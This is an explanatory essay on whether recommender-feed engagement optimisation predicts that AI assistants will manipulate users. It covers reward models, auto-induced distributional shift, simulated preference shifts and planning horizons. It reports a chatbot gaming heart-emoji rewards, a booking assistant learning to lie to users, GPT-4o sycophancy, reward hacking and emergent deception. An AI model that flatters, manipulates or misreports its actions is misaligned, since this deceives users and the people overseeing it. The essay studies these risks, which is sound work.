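# Where the Comparison Between Recommender Systems and AI Assistants Breaks Down

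## Recommender systems, AI assistants and the claim that one predicts the other

A recommender system is software that selects and orders existing items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. LinkedIn, YouTube and TikTok use recommender systems for their feeds. An AI assistant is a general-purpose language model product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that generates responses and can use tools for the user. Companies improve both by measuring how people respond to them.

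That common practice underlies a familiar argument about AI risk. Social media companies tuned their feeds to raise engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time or return visits, and ended up with systems that influenced their users to increase it, though nobody had designed them to. Companies now tune assistants against similar measures, so the same thing should happen again with a far more capable system. How well the first case predicts the second depends on details of both technologies, starting with how engineers build them.

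### How a feed recommender works

A large platform holds far more items than a model could examine each time someone opens the app, so the system first selects a smaller set of candidates. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025) describe this step for the suggested posts in LinkedIn's feed in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*. Their system picks 2,000 posts out of hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds. A language model turns the member's profile and past activity into a list of numbers and does the same for each post. The system then picks the posts whose lists are closest to the member's.

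The next step is to predict what the user will do. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that ranks most of LinkedIn's feed traffic. The model takes in up to 1,000 posts from the member's recent history, along with what the member did with each one. For every candidate post, it then estimates the probability of a like, a comment, a share and a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time). X, formerly Twitter, does much the same. Its engineers released the feed's code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*, and the May version (X, 2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post.

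The system then folds the predictions into one score per post:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts for 1 point, a reply for 10 and a report for −100. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so its score is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has chances of 4%, 3% and 0.1%, so its score is 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. Post B ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and twice as many would report it. The company chooses the weights, and they strongly affect the ranking.

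After sorting posts by score, the system filters out spam and other banned material and mixes in advertisements. It logs what the user does with each post for use as training data. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily with such data, so each update is trained on responses to feeds that earlier versions arranged.

Training rewards LinkedIn's ranking model for predicting reactions accurately, including when it correctly predicts that a member will ignore a post. Engagement rises because the system sorts posts by these predictions, and because the company replaces one model with another when the new one produces more engagement.

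The system learns about people mostly from implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as a click or a pause, that it treats as a judgement. *Shape Your Feed* (2026), a proposal for adding a conversational agent to a feed, calls the standard arrangement "passive ranking", in which the user has no direct way to state a wish. That description is slightly too strong for X, where a user can mark a post as "not interested". But even that deliberate judgement is one more predicted action in the same weighted sum.

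### How developers build an assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, which is a language model pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's pretraining text came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A base model can continue almost any document, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

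OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows in unusual detail. The company first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. A reward signal is the number that training pushes a model to increase. Developers combine several signals from quite different sources.

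Paid raters are one source. Anthropic, for instance, engages crowd workers who select the answer they prefer. People cannot rate the enormous number of responses that training produces, so developers usually train a second model, a reward model, to stand in for them. It gives each answer a number r, fitted so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If A's score is 2 points higher, the rater should choose A about 88% of the time. The assistant is then trained to get higher scores, which also reflect the raters' tastes and blind spots.

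When a task has a checkable answer, a program can score the output without relying on any user's opinion. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts such programs, including unit tests for code and exact-match checks for sums, with learned judges. A program's score can still mislead. Verma reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. Raising a reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and it can happen even when there is no human to flatter.

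Users are the third source, and the one most like a feed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a reader would give an answer a heart emoji. The researchers used it alongside reward models for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. In the most aggressive version, hearts had a weight of 0.3. The assistant wrote four candidate answers at a time, and training used the one that scored best. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where it started.

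Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it through offline evaluations, safety checks and hands-on sessions with its own experts. It then runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of the model and compares metrics such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users' reactions can therefore shape an assistant both as a reward during training and as a metric in the launch decision. A developer that removes them from training may well still use them to decide whether to launch.

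### The precedent as an argument

Laid out in steps, the argument from recommenders to assistants looks like this:

1. Companies improve feeds against engagement, which they can measure, as a stand-in for value to the user, which they mostly cannot.
2. Engagement and the user's interests sometimes part.
3. What people see can change what they do later, so one way to raise engagement is to change the people.
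4. Enough optimization against a number will find such ways, even when no engineer intended it.
5. Recommender systems did find them, and their users changed as a result.
6. Companies improve assistants against numbers that also depend on users' reactions, and assistants are more capable than recommenders.
7. So assistants will come to work on their users to raise those numbers.

A recent study of X's feed supports the second step. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the better the algorithm tracked people's behaviour, the further it moved from what they cared about. The fourth step is less secure than it looks, because the first three establish at most an incentive to influence people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it. A system has an incentive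 to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training, but it may never do so, because it has too little data or capacity or because training settles on another solution.

This is a precedent only because of the fifth step. Without it, the argument is a theoretical prediction about assistants, which may be correct but has no history behind it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its strongest form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that algorithms designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item, change people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than showing them what they already like.Ploys of this kind work because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. Russell says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable,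 so the algorithm benefits from making more users extreme. It "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which in this case is the user's mind. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

Russell claims that the algorithm changes what people want, that it does so because this increases its reward, and that this has already happened. This is a much bolder claim than that feeds show people too much junk. Whether any real feed has changed people's preferences for this reason is disputed. Whether one could do so depends partly on the time horizon over which it is trained to maximize reward.

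Milder mechanisms can produce some of the same symptoms. A viewer who discovers a new channel becomes more likely to click on its next video, and so easier to predict, without any change in underlying tastes. People who post content also respond to how it is ranked. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians, who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. A feed can therefore grow angrier even if the algorithm hasn't changed any reader's mind.

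### Three senses of emergent optimization

The phrase "emergent optimization" comes from *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023). He uses "emergent" for a qualitative change in behaviour brought about by a quantitative increase in scale, and "optimization" for choosing from a diverse space of actions based on their long-term consequences. He rates systems on horizon (how far ahead they weigh consequences) and breadth of action. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has a long horizon but can only place stones on a board. A future personal assistant that could browse the internet, run code and carry out long plans would rate high on both. None of his four examples is a recommender, but one that ranks each post by the immediate reaction it is likely to get would rate low on horizon.

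Steinhardt expects optimization to emerge because capabilities that help a model do better in training tend to appear eventually, and because complex strategies tend to displace simple ones as models and datasets grow. This worries him because a system that searches more widely has more ways to hack its reward. He estimated a greater than 50% chance that emergent deception and emergent optimization would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

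People who cite recommender systems as a warning often mean something broader, namely any behaviour that raises a score in ways nobody designed. This usage conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest is company-level optimization, in which the developer keeps whichever version scores better, whatever the model itself does. LinkedIn moved most of its feed's traffic to a new ranking model after Hertel and colleagues measured 2.10% more time spent and 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares in A/B tests. A chatbot example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company launched after the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This kind of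 selection doesn't require the model to understand users or the company to know why one version scored better. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeated retraining and tuning might push a feed towards long-term manipulative strategies even if each model in the series is trained only on short-term metrics.

Learned influence means that a model has picked up behaviour that scores well because of its effect on the person who rates or uses it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that feed rankers may have learned to recognise anger-inducing or sensational posts and move them up. They call this plausible rather than established, since supply and demand could explain part of the pattern, but they note that platforms have had to deliberately push such material back down. The chatbot case is clearer. When Han and colleagues optimised a chatbot too strongly for heart reactions, it began repeating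 closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to collect them.

The strongest sense is planning towards a score, where the model works out new ways to raise the score in situations it was not trained on. This is the closest of the three to Steinhardt's meaning. In his hypothetical example, a chatbot is given the task of maximizing its user's long-term success and well-being. The two goals conflict because success can be stressful, and the chatbot finds that it can do well on both by gradually persuading the user to accept easier standards of success. A feed equivalent would be a recommender that is given a new format, such as live audio, and works out from its data on a lonely user which broadcasts would bring that person back every night, with no record of anyone responding to such broadcasts.

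Steinhardt would probably classify much of learned influence as emergent deception, his other term, which he defines as fooling or manipulating the supervisor instead of doing the task because this earns equal or better reward. That definition doesn't require intent. Neither of his terms covers company-level optimization, because people make the choices. Russell's claim is harder to classify because his description of an algorithm that acts like a rational entity suggests planning, but learned influence would be enough to produce the outcome he describes if training rewarded it.

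### Five differences between the two technologies

A reader can accept everything Russell says about feeds and still doubt that it applies to assistants, because the two products differ in what they can do, who pays for them and what their developers measure. They sometimes overlap, though, since some feeds now include a conversational agent and, in its experiment, Meta trained an assistant on the kind of quick reaction that feeds have long collected. The table describes the typical case of each.

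| Difference | Recommender system | AI assistant | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of action | Ranks a fixed set of existing items | Writes open-ended language and uses tools | Does a wider range of action offer more ways to raise a score by influencing people? |
| Revenue | Largely advertising | Largely subscriptions and paid usage | Does a company still gain from extra use when the user pays a fee? |
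| Feedback | Mostly implicit, such as clicks and dwell time | More often explicit, such as thumbs-up ratings and raters' choices | Do deliberate judgements follow users' interests more closely than behaviour does, or do they reward flattery? |
| Source of content | Third parties, who adapt to the ranking | The model itself | Does influence become easier to learn, or easier to prevent, when the developer's own model writes every word? |
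| Evidence of harm | A long and disputed record | A much shorter record, so the argument leans on the recommender's | Did recommenders change or harm their users in the way the precedent assumes? |

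## Formal models of when a system gains by changing its users

Russell's account holds only if a feed can gain clicks by changing its user. Whether a feed can do this depends on which clicks its training counts. An example with two items and two visits is enough to show why.

### A two-step example

Suppose a feed shows a user one item per visit. The user clicks item A with probability 0.5, and A leaves the user unchanged. The user clicks item B with probability 0.4, but B raises the probability of a click on the next visit to 0.9, whatever the feed shows then.

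A myopic system counts only the next response. It shows A on both visits because A's 0.5 expected clicks exceed B's 0.4, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A system that plans over both visits shows B first, which loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first visit but gains 0.4 on the second, for a total of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

The two systems have the same user and the same items, and differ only in their planning horizon. The planner can discount the second click and still favor B. If the second click counts γ times as much as the first, B has the higher total when 0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, or γ > 0.25.

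Real after-effects are presumably much smaller. If B permanently raised the click probability by 0.001, the feed would need 100 further visits to recover what it gave up. Distinguishing an effect of that size from chance would take roughly two million users per item. The forum user zdgroff (2021) raised a similar doubt about Russell's claim in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, arguing that noise and the gain from showing people what they already like would swamp any gain from changing them. A very large platform has enough data, but its learning method still has to connect today's click with an item shown months ago.

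A commenter in the same thread proposed a test that closely matches the example. The algorithm must choose between a post that a user is likely to click and one that the user is less likely to click but that polarizes anyone who does. The commenter also suspected that extreme content attracts clicks immediately, in which case a myopic feed would show it too. A feed full of extreme posts is therefore no evidence of a long horizon. Better evidence would be a feed that passes over the post more likely to be clicked in favor of the polarizing one.

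### Auto-induced distributional shift

Item B is an example of what *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls auto-induced distributional shift, which is any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A feed's inputs are its users, so it can raise its accuracy by changing what a given person clicks. It can also raise its average accuracy without changing anyone's preferences, by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

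The changes a system causes in its users can be good. A collision alarm, for example, prevents the crash it predicted by making the driver brake. The problem arises when the developer wants better predictions, but the score rises just as much if users become easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions that people often confuse. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the two-step example, the incentive to show B is present for both systems because B raises total clicks. It stays hidden from the myopic system because all of B's benefit comes after the only response that counts for that system.

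The case for keeping feeds myopic is that a shift in users can improve only future performance, which a myopic learner isn't rewarded for. But hiding the incentive to change users doesn't rule out changing them. A myopic feed may still show B by accident, and its objective doesn't reward keeping users' tastes the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer not to reward that, since people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

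### How an outer loop restores the horizon

Developers usually train a model several times with different settings and keep the best version. Krueger and colleagues modelled this with population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner can be myopic in its own training (the inner loop) while the selection among learners (the outer loop) responds to performance over a longer period.

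"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two small environments, called unit tests, which a learner passes if it does not influence its own future inputs. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but makes the next prediction easier.

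The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Steady cooperation therefore earns 0 per round, while steady defection earns −1/2. A myopic learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here, despite its name, because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future, as the planner does when it shows B.

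Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests when there was no outer loop. They often failed under population-based training with large populations, even though each learner's own training still gave no weight to future outcomes. More frequent selection also raised the failure rate.

Selection works over a longer stretch of time than training does, but this seems to explain only part of the cooperation. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the sum of the last T rewards, learners cooperated only when T was greater than one. Population-based training, however, had produced cooperation even with selection at every step, so the longer timescale can't be the only cause. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, which puts it in the better row of the table. Its previous move raises its current reward, so selection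 on current reward favours it.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, could make the same mistake without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled into cooperating most of the time. That result is fragile because it depended on a fixed starting state and an artificial first memory. Without such an initialization, the learner always defected.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary product comparison. Suppose a company tests two myopic versions of its feed over both visits. Version 1 predicts clicks correctly and shows A. Version 2 wrongly puts the chance of a click on B at 0.6, so it shows B. Version 2 gets 1.3 clicks to version 1's 1.0, so the company keeps it despite its worse predictions. Neither version planned ahead, but the company selected for clicks over the full length of the A/B test, a longer horizon than the one used in training. If the test had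 ended after one visit, version 1 would have won by 0.5 clicks to 0.4.

This kind of selection is company-level optimization, and it can only choose among versions that already exist. Picking one version out of N supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for a choice between two and about ten for a choice among a thousand. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent selection to get their strongest effects. A company that compares a few versions a month could plausibly end up selecting a crude habit that brings people back, but is unlikely to arrive at an elaborate strategy.

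The researchers also simulated a news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article, to see what an outer loop might do to a feed. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the current user will click and puts its top choice first. Each type of user becomes more or less loyal to the service depending on its interest in the top article. Its interest in that article's topic always grows, to imitate the way repetition makes a claim seem truer.

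Population-based training, with selection on accuracy every ten steps, made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Selection produced more change in users than ordinary training did at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was lower. This simulation shows that a developer can increase the change in users without changing the metric, by adding a round of selection. It can't show that readers of real news change, because its users change by construction.

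### Swapping users between versions

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment before it can benefit from the changes it caused. In the product comparison, the company would swap the two groups of users after the first visit. Version 1, the better predictor, would now earn more than version 2. It would earn 0.5 from its own users and then 0.9 from the people version 2 had changed, a total of 1.4, while version 2 would earn 0.4 twice, a total of 0.8.

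In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it had no significant effect on how far users shifted. The researchers think this is because the copies of the user population diverge, so the best behaviour for one copy is no longer the best for another. Real user groups would presumably diverge too. Constant swapping would also hide benefits that appear slowly, such as when people come to appreciate an app after a month.

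### Simulated users whose preferences move

In the news simulation a fixed rule pushes interests towards whatever the feed promotes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users with more of a mind of their own. A user's preferences at time t are a direction, u, and each item is also a direction, x. Engagement is their product, u·x, which is largest when the two point the same way. The feed offers a selection of items, and the user picks one with

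P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × e^(β u·x)

β measures how consistently the user picks what they like. At β = 0 they choose without regard to taste, and at a high β they nearly always pick their favourite.

Preferences then move, following a model from economics in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. Someone who expects to hear mostly jazz does better by learning to like jazz, but also wants to enjoy today's music with their current tastes. The researchers started everyone near 130° on a circle of tastes and let β, which controls how consistently people choose, vary around it, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. People near the peaks choose more consistently, so a feed can get more engagement from them. The simulation therefore has Russell's incentive built in.

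A feed trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement had an incentive to change users' preferences. It moved them far from where they started and gathered them in one region. Without that incentive, a myopic feed still moved users towards the same region, but less strongly. Users who saw random selections stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

Engagement alone can't measure a loss here, because a user whose preferences have been completely rewritten still counts as a success if they keep clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore define "safe shifts", which are preference changes they are prepared to trust, and use them to rescore the feed's choices. They calculate how engaging the items the user picked would have been to the same person with the trusted preferences. One trusted baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" path, the preferences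 the user would have developed if the feed had selected items at random.

| Feed | Engagement | Rescored by initial preferences | Rescored by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, trained on the sum | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, trained on the sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

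The long-horizon feed got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, from items that would have had no value to the users as they first arrived. Training on all three scores with equal weight largely reversed this. It also reduced engagement by 30% relative to the unrestricted long-horizon feed, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. That put engagement below the myopic feed's level, so a company that launches whatever scores best on engagement would reject the change.

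A platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also tested whether it could estimate them from records of what people saw and chose. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories, and its estimates were nearly as good as those calculated exactly from the true rules. When feeds were trained against this learned model, the one trained with the safe-shift scores still scored higher (15.52) than the unrestricted one trained without them (3.36). But the learned model rated the unrestricted feed at 7.17, more than twice its true score. That feed was the most important one to flag, and the model's ratings were most inflated for it.

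The method also assumes a known rule for how people choose, and it uses random selections to represent life without a feed. Carroll and colleagues say they picked a setting where reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result for Q-learning, which consistently learned to polarize simulated users early so that later recommendations would succeed more often. Long-horizon training reliably finds the item B strategy when users are malleable enough, but measuring how malleable people are requires experiments on people.

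### When a short horizon makes things worse

Long horizons can give a system a reason to change its users, but shortening them may not solve the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds that horizon length has three effects, one of which favours longer horizons.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained over three steps can't learn a plan that needs ten. It also gives later rewards more time to outweigh the initial loss from influencing someone. In one example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates further conspiracy theories at 100. Over two steps, exposing him yields −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system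 gets a higher total by converting him.

The researchers proved a general version for simple settings in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, changing the person is always the best policy over a long enough horizon. This is because the initial loss of reward happens only once, and its share of the total shrinks with every further step.

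But a longer horizon can also account for losses that a shorter one misses, as in the standard example of clickbait. Replace item B in the two-step example with an item C, which the user clicks with probability 0.7 and which lowers the chance of a click on the next visit to 0.2. The myopic feed shows C first, for an expected total of 0.9 clicks. The two-step planner shows A first and C on the last visit, when it can't reduce later clicks, for an expected total of 1.2. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

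These calculations don't show whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers from Bob's example in a second one, where an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana off the sofa. She dislikes the nudge but is glad of it once she is moving. Most people would object to the system that influences Bob, while many would pay for Diana's trainer. A developer that forbids all influence would rule out AI tutors and therapists as well as manipulative systems.

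### Horizons for assistants

An assistant's horizon depends on whether its developer rewards a single reply, a whole conversation, a completed task or a user's return. The assistant gains by changing a user's state of mind only if the horizon is long enough and that state affects the reward.

Rewarding each reply separately gives the shortest horizon. This rules out item B if the benefit arrives in a later reply, but it doesn't rule out influence within a reply. A short horizon therefore protects users of assistants less well than users of feeds, because a rater reads an answer before judging it, and the answer can influence the judgment. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human preferences to scoring Bob's case by what he thinks at the end. Bob gives 100 if converted and 10 if not, so converting him scores higher even with a horizon of one. The researchers expect this kind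 of training to encourage language models to flatter, sound authoritative and hide inconvenient information.

**Reward per conversation.** When an assistant is rewarded over a whole conversation, an early reply can raise the reward it earns twenty turns later. The assistant might gain by agreeing with a doubtful premise at the start if the user then rates later replies more highly. A fixed reward model carries a different risk. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie approved of at the outset, including some unhealthy patterns of thought. Over many turns, the chatbot would earn the most reward by encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

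When an assistant is rewarded for each completed task, the horizon may cover hours of work, but the user's opinion has little effect on the reward if a program checks the result. If the user decides whether the task is finished, the assistant again has an incentive to change the user, because lower standards are easier to meet. A long horizon with an automated check may therefore give the assistant less incentive to change the user than a short horizon with a human judge, although the assistant can still cheat the check.

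A system rewarded for each returning user has a long horizon, and its reward depends entirely on what the user does. This is the nearest equivalent to Russell's feed, and some chatbot developers have trained on return visits. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well. If soothing her worries about health satisfies her more in the long run than encouraging good habits, training on her future satisfaction favours soothing her, which leaves her content but with the diet she had asked the assistant to help her avoid.

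A developer can also introduce a longer horizon unintentionally by training each version on single replies but launching the one with the highest usage over a month. This repeats the comparison of the two feeds. The mix of users can also change. If a flattering assistant annoys a tenth of its users so much that they leave, the average rating will rise and later versions will learn from people who like flattery, even though nobody's taste has changed.

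### Whether the system can plan

An incentive does less harm if the system can't find a way to act on it in unfamiliar circumstances. Around October 2021, Ivan Vendrov and Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about whether recommender systems could find one. Vendrov and Nixon had argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post that making recommenders serve their users' values would also help align far more capable AI, and guessed that it might solve 1–10% of that problem.

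Shah saw much less overlap. He held that the central difficulty in AI alignment is that a system acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it has not seen before, and that recommender systems don't do this. Vendrov agreed that this was the crux but disputed Shah's claim about recommenders. He thought those trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing share, could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective, and that they met new situations all the time because the world kept changing. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning seemed to Shah to repeat what had worked before, with possible exceptions only among the largest, such as the game-playing programs AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

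The simulations fit Shah's description better. Their feeds learned to shift users by trial and error, in much the same kind of environment as the one in which the researchers scored them. A system can learn from experience that B raises its score without being able to work out that some new kind of item would too, so it can learn to influence users without planning towards a score.

Assistants in 2026 are on Vendrov's side of the line. An assistant can read an unfamiliar codebase, make a plan, run the tests and change course when they fail, and people use it precisely because it can do this. Shah's reason for setting recommenders aside therefore doesn't apply to assistants, and if anything, assistants with a reason to influence someone could do more than the precedent suggests. But their plans normally serve the task the user has set, and skill at planning doesn't by itself make them pursue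 the user's approval. Flattery, a well-documented way in which assistants influence people, needs no plan and still looks like repetition of behavior that once scored well.

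## Ranking existing items compared with writing new ones

An assistant writes its own replies, so it can flatter its user, while a feed can flatter only if someone has already posted something flattering and the system finds it. The range of possible outputs and the source of the content affect how high a score optimization can reach and whether optimization changes a catalogue or a model.

### What each system can do

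*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) points out that a recommender's value to users depends on what creators decide to make. A recommender can't show a user a video that would keep them up for another hour if nobody has uploaded one.

A ranker still has more options than the number of items suggests. Choosing ten posts in order from 1,000 candidates allows about 10³⁰ different feeds. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024) argue in *Recommender Ecosystems* that a recommender chooses a policy, a rule that maps a user's whole history to the next item, because people get value from sequences as well as from single items. A sequence can also trap people even if each item in it is harmless. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a long video series that people keep watching because they have already put hours into it.

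A post reads the same to everyone who sees it, but an assistant can bring up a worry the user mentioned two messages ago, answer an objection, and try a different argument when the first one fails. It can also act through tools and then report what it did, which a feed does not do. A user who sees only the report has to trust it, but in one training experiment a booking assistant learned to lie to simulated users.

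A wider range of action can also create an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with little power over people has little to gain from trying to change them, while one that can influence them easily will often gain from doing so. They list restricting what the system can do as one remedy. A ranker is already restricted in this way, but the same restriction on an assistant would remove most of what people use it for.

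### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

A simple model puts numbers on this difference. Suppose that every item has a score for a given user, that the scores follow a normal distribution, and that we measure them in standard deviations above the average. An item picked at random scores 0 on average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected score of the best of n items, which holds for n up to 100 million:

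expected best of n ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The best of 1,000 items scores about 3.2, the best of a million about 4.9 and the best of 100 million about 5.7. Growing the catalogue from 1,000 items to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations to the best score. A ranker that predicts perfectly can find the best item in the catalogue, but it can't do better until someone makes a better item.

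An assistant can be trained on the best of its four replies to each prompt, as in Meta's experiment with heart reactions. The best of four draws scores 1.03 on average. If training raises the assistant's average reply to that level and leaves the spread of scores unchanged, the next round adds another 1.03. After five such rounds, the average reply scores 5.15, which is higher than the average score for the best of a million draws and roughly equal to that for the best of four million.

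Each step in that process compares at most four replies. Similarly, a breeder who keeps the best of each litter can end up with animals unlike any in the original stock, as long as each generation still varies.

### Why real training falls short

The spread usually changes as training proceeds. If training copies the winners exactly, the next four replies all come from the better end of the old range, so they differ less from one another. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that taking the best of N replies from a model that already matches best-of-N is the same as taking the best of N² replies from the original model. Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to choosing the best of 4⁵ = 1,024 replies from the original model.

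| Rounds of best-of-4 | Average score with a fixed spread | Average score when training copies the winners exactly | Number of original replies with an equally good best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 2.34 | 64 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 2.82 | 256 |
| 5 | 5.15 | 3.25 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10.29 | 4.88 | 1,048,576 |

With exact copying, the assistant needs five rounds to get about as far as a ranker does with 1,000 items, and ten rounds to match the best of a million.

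Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a more general result about models retrained on outputs that people picked. Their motivating case is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favourite, and the enlarged pictures end up in training datasets. The guaranteed gain in each round of retraining is proportional to the variance of the scores, which shrinks towards zero. The model ends up producing only the highest-scoring kind of output it could produce at the start.

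That loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can keep producing varied output if different reward functions are used in turn to select the winning outputs. Suppose raters who like warmth make 70% of the choices and raters who like bluntness make the other 30%. If the two groups' favourite replies barely overlap, the model ends up writing warm and blunt replies in roughly those proportions. This preserves variety but doesn't raise the ceiling on what the model can write, because the original model could already write both kinds.

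These proofs assume that training is perfect copying, but real training is not. A neural network that learns that warmer replies win may write replies warmer than any it had a realistic chance of writing before. New prompts also bring new variety. Real assistants probably fall somewhere between the two middle columns of the table, but the arithmetic doesn't determine where.

Developers also penalize drift from the starting model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that takes account of both this penalty and the amount of preference data:

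gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and K is the permitted drift in nats, a unit of information. M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

A gain of 5.15 standard deviations requires a drift of at least 13 nats. Roughly speaking, a typical reply from the new model would be half a million times as likely as it was under the old one. If a developer allows only 5 nats, the gain can't exceed 3.2, about the same as the best of 1,000 items. Too little data also limits the gain. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the limit is 3.3, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 3.9.

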